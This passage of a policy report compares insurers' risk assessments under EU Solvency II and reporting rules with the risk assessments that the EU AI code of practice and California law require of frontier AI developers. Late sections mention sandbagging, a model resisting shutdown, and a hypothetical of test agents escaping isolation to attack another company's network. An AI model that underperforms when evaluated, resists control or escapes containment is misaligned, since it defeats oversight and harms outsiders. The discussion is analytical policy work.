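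The coal insurer could afford to pay for its share of the harm from one power station, but nobody has made it liable, so the judgment-proof problem doesn't explain its behaviour. More capital would help in the case of the dangerous firm, but it wouldn't address the harm from coal.

### Double materiality

Lawmakers can require a company to report harm it causes even if that harm costs the company nothing. Under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), a company reports both how social and environmental matters affect it and how it affects people and the environment, a principle called double materiality. The coal insurer might find that climate change poses little risk to its own finances and still have to report a material effect on the climate.

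A published report doesn't make the company pay for the harm it causes, but it can help other people make the company pay. Customers and investors can avoid the company, and campaigners can use the report's figures in a lawsuit or to argue for a new law. Some of the harm may then appear in the ORSA as a risk to the company.

The EU cut back these rules in 2026 in a directive known as Omnibus I. According to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*, large companies previously had to report if they met two of three criteria: 250 employees, a €25 million balance sheet and €50 million of turnover. Now only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million of turnover must report. Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026) gives 19 March 2027 as the deadline for putting the reporting changes into national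 law.

The EU kept double materiality for the companies still covered but now requires less of them, according to Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive published*. It dropped the planned sector-specific standards and gave companies wider rights to withhold information (Exten-Wright, 2026, *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*). Companies also no longer need to repeat the materiality assessment every year, according to *CSRD and Omnibus* (2026) by the consultancy Greenstep.

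The number of employees is a poor guide to the harm an insurer can do. A reinsurer with 600 employees could collect €3 billion in premiums, much of it for coal and oil projects, and fall outside the reporting rules unless it belonged to a larger group. It would still need a sustainability plan under Solvency II, but Article 44(2b) limits that plan to "financial risks", which are risks to the insurer.

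A separate EU law on due diligence goes further than reporting, because it requires companies to look for harm in their operations and supply chains and deal with it. But Omnibus I restricted the law to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion of turnover, according to the National Law Review. Exten-Wright reports that the EU also reduced the liability and fines under it.

### The exception in Article 45

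Under one provision of the amended Solvency II Directive, an ORSA can directly cover harm to others. Article 45(1)(e)(ii) allows a supervisor to ask an insurer to analyse which of its activities could affect the economy and financial markets and "turn into sources of systemic risk". Systemic risk is the danger that trouble spreads through the financial system.

Suppose an insurer plans to sell €5 billion of bonds from coal and steel companies as soon as a high carbon price looks likely. In an ordinary ORSA, this is a sensible way to limit its losses. But a sale of that size could push down prices and cause losses for every other owner of the bonds. An insurer answering a request under the exception would have to consider those losses if they could spread through the financial system.

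This narrow exception applies only when the supervisor makes a reasoned request, and it doesn't cover small and non-complex insurers or certain others approved for lighter rules. Before asking a subsidiary, the supervisor must consider whether the parent company's analysis already covers the subsidiary's circumstances. The European Commission seems to have wanted a broader duty. The summary of its proposal in Hogan Lovells' *Macro-prudential tools [EU]* has insurers assessing "reciprocally how their activities may affect market drivers", and doesn't mention a request.

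EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on the proposal for Regulatory Technical Standards on applicability criteria* (2024) proposed that supervisors normally select insurers and groups with more than €12 billion of assets. Supervisors could add smaller ones or remove larger ones based on factors such as their use of derivatives, concentrated investments, need for cash and links with other financial companies. EIOPA (2025) raised the threshold to €20 billion in the version it sent to the Commission that November.

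These criteria are almost entirely financial, so an insurer could help cause a town to flood or thousands of people to fall ill without receiving a request, as long as the financial system was safe.

The directive's wording may leave slightly more room than this. Article 45(1a) counts climate change and pandemics among the "macroeconomic and financial markets' developments" that insurers must consider. On a literal reading, a supervisor could therefore ask a large insurer how its coal business affects the climate. But the supervisor would have to explain how that business could become a source of systemic risk, which is hard for one insurer's share of the coal market. EIOPA's 2024 draft included a criterion for activities that could "generate spillover effects", which might help the supervisor. Insurance Europe called this criterion vague and wanted EIOPA to clarify or delete it.

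When supervisors do receive these analyses, they have to combine them and tell the insurers what to consider next time. They also share their findings with the authority responsible for financial stability, if that is a different body. The exception does not require the insurer to stop the activity.

### One assessment or two?

Insurers want to keep the assessment of risks to the firm separate from the assessment of harm it causes. GDV, the German insurance association, warned in its *Position Paper on the implementation of macroprudential provisions* that adding goals to the ORSA could impair its core purpose. Insurance Europe wanted supervisors to use the exception only in "very exceptional cases". Both argued that an insurer can hardly work out its own contribution to systemic risk, because it depends on what other companies do.

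They also foresaw conflicts with policyholders' interests, and the bond sale shows how these could arise. If the insurer sold slowly to avoid disturbing the market and prices fell by another 2 per cent, it would lose €100 million that it could have used to pay claims. A board needs to know whether the ORSA is meant to protect policyholders or the other owners of the bonds.

The supervisor's mandate is a stronger reason for separation. EIOPA described the protection of policyholders as the main objective of insurance supervision, alongside financial stability and a working single market. A solvency supervisor has little expertise in deciding how much pollution is acceptable, and voters haven't asked it to decide. The ORSA report is also confidential, so the people a firm might harm would never see what it wrote about them. A firm might also write less candidly about risks to itself if it feared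 that a court could use the report against it.

Supporters of assessing risks to the firm and harm it causes together can point to harm that no single firm would notice. The ESRB (2024), the European body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, welcomed the requirement for insurers to take a wider view in their underwriting, investment and risk management. EIOPA expected the requirement mainly to make insurers more aware of how their decisions could affect others. It thought the costs would be limited, and Insurance Europe said EIOPA had significantly underestimated them, but neither gave figures.

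The supervisor can combine insurers' planned sales, as it could their planned reinsurance, so the difficulty of calculating a contribution to systemic risk is also a weaker objection than it seems. Because the ORSA feeds into the board's planning, it may also have more influence on what the insurer sells than a sustainability report written by another department.

The two questions need separate answers, but a firm can often use the same calculation for both. To know whether an accident would ruin it, the firm has to estimate the harm at least up to the level of its capital. It could continue the estimate past that point and record both results. For the firm with €10 billion of capital, these would be €10 million a year for itself and €1 billion a year for society. But recording the larger figure would not make the other €24 million of safety spending profitable. For that spending to happen,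 the firm would have to send the figure to an authority that can order it, and a solvency supervisor usually cannot order spending to prevent harm outside the financial system.

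## What carries over to other emerging risks and to frontier AI?

Lawmakers can do for frontier AI most of what they did for climate change: name the risk, make companies write scenarios for it and accept rough answers. The EU has largely done so. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice must also hold back a model if it finds the model's risks unacceptable, which goes further than anything in the ORSA. The slow timetable and the shared science behind climate scenarios don't carry over.

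Insurance supervisors have been slower to extend the approach to other risks. For nature loss and AI, they have no equivalent of the two climate scenarios, and for cyber attacks they have mostly worked on their own scenarios.

### Nature loss, cyber attacks and AI in insurance

Biodiversity loss is the emerging risk most closely related to climate change. EIOPA's *Report on biodiversity risk management by insurers* (2025) was the first European supervisory report on how insurers deal with it. About one insurer in five mentioned biodiversity in its ORSA, usually without figures (EIOPA, 2025). Those ORSAs date from 2023, according to *EIOPA* (2025), a summary by the consultancy iason. Insurers mainly saw biodiversity loss as a threat to their reputation (EIOPA, 2025), yet about 30 per cent of the corporate bonds and shares that insurers hold directly depend on at least one service from nature,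 such as pollination.

According to DLA Piper's *Biodiversity Risks in Insurance* (2025), existing rules already require insurers to test material biodiversity risks with scenarios. It suggests, for example, that farm insurers look at a decline in pollinators and property insurers at the loss of wetlands that hold back floods. If this interpretation is right, most insurers are neglecting a duty they already have, as they did with climate scenarios until EIOPA named the risk in 2021.

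This is some evidence that naming a risk matters, but biodiversity is also harder to measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, while a marsh protects only the towns near it. EIOPA mentioned that global metrics are lacking and that biodiversity risks are difficult to separate from climate risks. Biodiversity has no equivalent of degrees of warming, so EIOPA could hardly ask for one scenario below a limit and one above it.

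Suppose an insurer pays €2 million a year in flood claims in a town that a marsh protects. Draining the marsh would double the claims, and climate change would raise them by half. If the insurer studied the two separately and added the increases, it would expect to pay €5 million. But if the effects multiply, it would pay €6 million.

Europe's actuaries wanted a phased approach because the field was at an early stage, according to AAE's *Consultation on a report on biodiversity risk management by insurers* (2025). EIOPA thought gaps in the models should not delay progress, and planned to work with insurers on data, models and scenarios.

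Insurers often didn't know which losses from cyber attacks they had promised to cover. EIOPA's *Cyber underwriting strategy* (2020) concluded from a 2018 questionnaire that insurers were not fully aware of their potential exposure. One reason was "silent" cyber cover, which Chambers' *EIOPA issues supervisory statement on the management of non-affirmative cyber risk exposures* describes as cover that a policy neither includes nor excludes. For example, if hackers overheat a factory's machines and start a fire, the insurer may have to pay under an ordinary property policy. British insurers were similarly surprised in 2020 by what their business interruption policies covered.

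EIOPA's *Methodological principles of insurance stress testing* (2023) sets out five cyber scenarios: a cloud outage, ransomware, an attack that overloads a company's systems, a data breach and a power cut. They cover attacks on insurers and policyholders' claims. EIOPA meant the principles to help design future stress tests, so they don't oblige insurers to include cyber scenarios in the ORSA. The British, Belgian and Singaporean supervisors had already tested insurers' cyber policies, according to riskcompliance.biz.

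A supervisor has a good reason to write this kind of scenario itself, because only it can see how far customers across the market rely on the same provider. Suppose an insurer sells cyber cover to 2,000 companies. In a normal year, 1 per cent of them claim €100,000 each, and the insurer pays €2 million. If 40 per cent of them use the same cloud provider and an outage costs each of those companies €100,000, the insurer pays €80 million. Other insurers' customers probably use that provider too.

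EIOPA's work on AI has concentrated on the systems that insurers use themselves. In its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025), EIOPA warned that AI could create new risks or increase existing ones, particularly because its results can be hard to explain. Like the 2021 climate opinion, it sets out how supervisors should apply existing law.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests for market shocks set off by automated systems, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. It accused them of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026) rejected that description on the Bank of England's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The committee published the official replies on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to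 its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

European supervisors may not need a new law to ask insurers about AI. From 2027 insurers must consider "other mass-scale events" in the ORSA, and a wave of AI-assisted cyber attacks could reasonably count as one.

### What AI developers must assess

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act uses the term for risks that come specifically from the most advanced capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. These include harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The term has a different meaning in insurance law.

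Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that they must always assess:

- the model helps someone cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident
- people lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model
- the model makes large, sophisticated cyber attacks possible
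- the model manipulates large numbers of people, or those who take important decisions.

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. The developer writes a scenario, such as criminals with little training attacking hospitals. It then tests whether the model could help them, giving the model tools at least as good as the criminals would have. It uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the model with risk tiers it defined in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and adds a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes ahead. It then explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

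California relies more on public disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk. According to CalMatters, they must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must update the framework every year and protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

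### The climate rules and the AI code compared

| Design choice | Climate scenarios in the ORSA | EU code for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk | Climate change | Four risks, plus others the developer identifies |
| Materiality | The insurer can find that it has no material exposure | The developer can't drop the four named risks |
| Scenarios | At least two, in set temperature ranges | An "appropriate" number for each risk |
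| Review | At least every three years | Usually every six months for a developer's most capable models |
| Precision | Rough or mainly written analysis to begin with | Scores, ranges or words, using the best available methods |
| Small companies | Small and non-complex insurers write no scenarios | Smaller developers can give less detail in reports |
| Unacceptable result | No automatic consequence | The developer must not proceed until it has reduced the risk |

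Naming specific risks in the rules has worked the same way in both fields and has the same drawback. AMICE feared that a fixed climate requirement would give insurers tunnel vision. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European Commissioner responsible for technology, raised a similar objection to a draft of the AI code. It argued that once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its developer must assess all such risks, without filtering them further by severity.

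Under the final text by Samwald and colleagues, a developer has to consider other dangers, such as harm to mental health or the concentration of power, but it can still leave out any that aren't specific to the most advanced capabilities. It might be able to leave out discrimination by a chatbot, for example, because much weaker models can discriminate too. An insurer can use similar judgement about the slow risks that Article 45a doesn't name.

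For the four named risks, the developer has no such escape at the start, but it can find one later. An insurer asks whether a risk is material, and a developer asks whether it is acceptable. Both answer by a standard they have chosen. Suppose a developer treats cyber risk as unacceptable once a model completes 60 of 100 test attacks, and a new model completes 52:

| What the developer assumes | Adjusted score | Below the limit of 60? |
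|---|---|---|
| Safety margin of 5 | 57 | Yes |
| Safety margin of 10 | 62 | No |
| Margin of 5, after retesting with better tools raises the score to 58 | 63 | No |

The code demands more here than insurance law. It requires the developer to justify its limits in advance, bring out the model's full abilities and normally let independent evaluators test the model too. If the developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, it can still proceed but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

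A developer can also do without outside evaluators and skip the six-monthly updates for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed an assessment. This saves pointless work, but it could let risk grow in small steps, much as an insurer can split flood risk into parts that each seem immaterial. If each new model were 3 per cent more capable than the one before and nobody considered 3 per cent material, the tenth would be 34 per cent more capable than the original. Samwald and colleagues tell developers to leave a wide margin for uncertainty, and the AI Office could require developers to compare each new model with the original as well.

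The code leaves the design of scenarios almost entirely to developers. One developer might describe an amateur attacking a hospital and another a professional gang attacking a power grid, and the AI Office couldn't use the results to rank their models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, offers sample scenarios and risk tiers in its *Safety Security Framework*. METR says the code doesn't prescribe the framework's wording. A free template could still become the kind of de facto standard that Insurance Europe feared, since copying it takes less work than writing something new.

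The intervals differ for good reason. The world warms by less than a tenth of a degree in three years, so a climate scenario goes out of date slowly. An AI capability that doubled every six months would grow 64-fold in that time. With the code's six-monthly updates, developers would account for the growth after one doubling. They must update sooner if an incident or a change to the model undermines their reasons for releasing it.

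The code has a shorter horizon, however. In its yearly framework review, a developer considers how it will develop and use models over the next 12 months and estimates when it will reach the next risk tier, which may be more than a year away. This is probably enough for a sudden cyber attack, but it is less suitable for harm that builds up slowly, such as a society's growing dependence on a few AI companies, which might never look urgent within any single year. Extending the horizon was the main purpose of the climate scenarios, and it is the feature least reflected in the AI rules.

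Forecasts that look only a short way ahead are easier to check. An insurer won't know for decades whether its scenario for 2055 was realistic, but a developer that expects to reach the next tier in 18 months and reaches it in six knows by then that its forecast was too slow. The code tells developers to consider the accuracy of similar past assessments when they set a safety margin, so a bad forecast should lead to a larger margin.

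Both sets of rules allow imprecise estimates. A developer can call a risk "moderate" or give ranges for its probability and cost. If it puts the chance of a major attack at between 0.1 and 1 per cent and the damage at between €10 billion and €100 billion, the expected loss is between €10 million and €1 billion. A developer that starts from a test score, such as 52 out of 100, still has to guess how much damage to hospitals the score implies, even though the score looks much more exact than these ranges. The conversion from score to damage resembles the damage function in a climate scenario and is at least as uncertain.

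Exemptions for small companies are harder to justify for AI. An insurer's size gives some idea of how many people would suffer if it failed, but a small company can train a dangerous model. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to BillTrack50. A well-funded start-up with few customers could fall below that limit.

The EU's threshold applies to the model instead. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, Samwald and his fellow chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier, could pass the threshold within a few years.

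### Where the comparison breaks down

Climate scenarios start from physics that nearly all scientists accept and from published emissions pathways. They become unreliable mostly in the later stages, when modellers convert warming into lost output or flood claims. With AI, even the first stage is in doubt. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the data and computing power used for it, can help predict how well a larger model will do on a test, but not whether criminals will use it or whether it will resist being shut down. No body like the NGFS produces scenarios that most AI developers use.

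An agreed set of scenarios might still be possible. The AI Office could write two or three, such as an attack on a hospital network by people with a stated budget and level of skill, and ask every developer to assess them alongside the developer's own. With 5 to 15 companies, it could also copy the second round of the British climate exercise. If developers argued that withholding a model would achieve little because a rival was about to release a similar one, the AI Office could ask all of them to answer again, assuming that their rivals also held back.

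Any common AI scenario would need frequent revision. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. By October 2026 all three companies had announced much stronger ones. The chairs wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. The general duties may stay current for two years, but a detailed scenario could be out of date before developers had finished assessing it.

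A larger difference is that insurers mostly face climate risk from outside, while AI developers create the risk they assess. An insurer that finds a serious flood risk can raise its prices or leave the area, but it can't prevent the flood. A developer can prevent harm by delaying a release, restricting who uses a model or stopping its training, so a rule about whether to proceed would be more useful here than in the ORSA. But the developer also loses revenue if it reports a bad result. Like any judgment-proof firm, it has weak incentives to prevent harm that exceeds its capital, because it couldn't pay for the excess. An assessment that considered only the developer's own losses would therefore miss most of such a harm. The AI Act avoids this by including harm to the public in the assessment.

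AI models can also behave differently during a test. Samwald and colleagues require developers to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it could because it detects that it is being evaluated. A flood model can be wrong, but not because the river behaves differently when an insurer measures it. An AI assessment may therefore rest on misleading evidence that more data of the same kind won't correct.

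Harm to outsiders could also happen very quickly. Suppose a developer tests how well its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) can attack computer systems. The agents get out of the isolated test environment and spend three days breaking into another company's network. The developer needs a further week to trace the attack to its agents.

A review every six months or every three years would not help during such a short attack. The danger also comes from the evaluation itself, which a developer would leave out if it wrote scenarios only about customers misusing a released model, just as insurers' pandemic scenarios left out closed restaurants. The EU code covers the whole life of a model, including development, and requires developers to isolate models so that they can't copy themselves elsewhere. However, it requires a full assessment only before release, and the developer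 chooses when to do lighter checks.

Rules on reporting incidents suit this kind of harm better than scenarios do. Under the code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. In this example, the AI Office would receive a report no later than 12 days after the attack ended. The code's limit for damage to critical infrastructure is two days. California's general limit is 15 days, according to BillTrack50. But a developer that is slow to trace an attack to its model will also report it late, because the clock doesn't start until it has done so.

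### Safety or paperwork?

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expected the code to move companies towards safer practices because it turns broad legal duties into concrete standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought it might also shape expectations outside Europe. The climate case partly supports these expectations. The general duty to assess all risks achieved little until EIOPA said what it expected, and some banks changed their lending after climate exercises even though the exercises had no pass or fail. An AI developer is under more pressure than those banks were, because it has to give the AI Office its reasons for releasing a model.

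Critics of the climate exercises have argued the opposite. AMICE warned that long-term scenarios could give boards a false sense of control, and Cochrane thought that regulators were making companies write fiction. Both objections could apply to AI. A developer could write a report of hundreds of pages, find every risk acceptable by its own criteria and release the model on schedule. Its board might then worry less about the model than it would have without the report.

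California's law is more open to this criticism. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency to achieve safety, and much narrower than the one Newsom had vetoed. Publication can still help if somebody reads the documents and acts on them. Journalists could compare a developer's framework with its conduct, and an employee who saw the developer break its promises could report this with some protection. But outsiders can only hold a company to what it has published, so a company that expects to be held to its promises has a reason to promise very little.

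In the EU, much depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to check the reports. If ten developers each had three leading models and updated their reports twice a year, the office would receive 60 reports a year. If four experts needed four weeks to check each one properly, the office would need about 21 people working full-time. With 300 models, it would need more than 200. The code's chairs wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier, because the staff were too busy with urgent deadlines.

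A reader with enough time could spot a decision the developer had made in advance. The code requires a developer to state the conditions under which its reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold, much like a reverse scenario. If a developer writes that it would withdraw a model once outsiders could easily remove its safeguards, and a researcher then removes them in an afternoon, the AI Office can ask why the model is still on sale. An expert should also notice if the developer names only conditions that could never arise.
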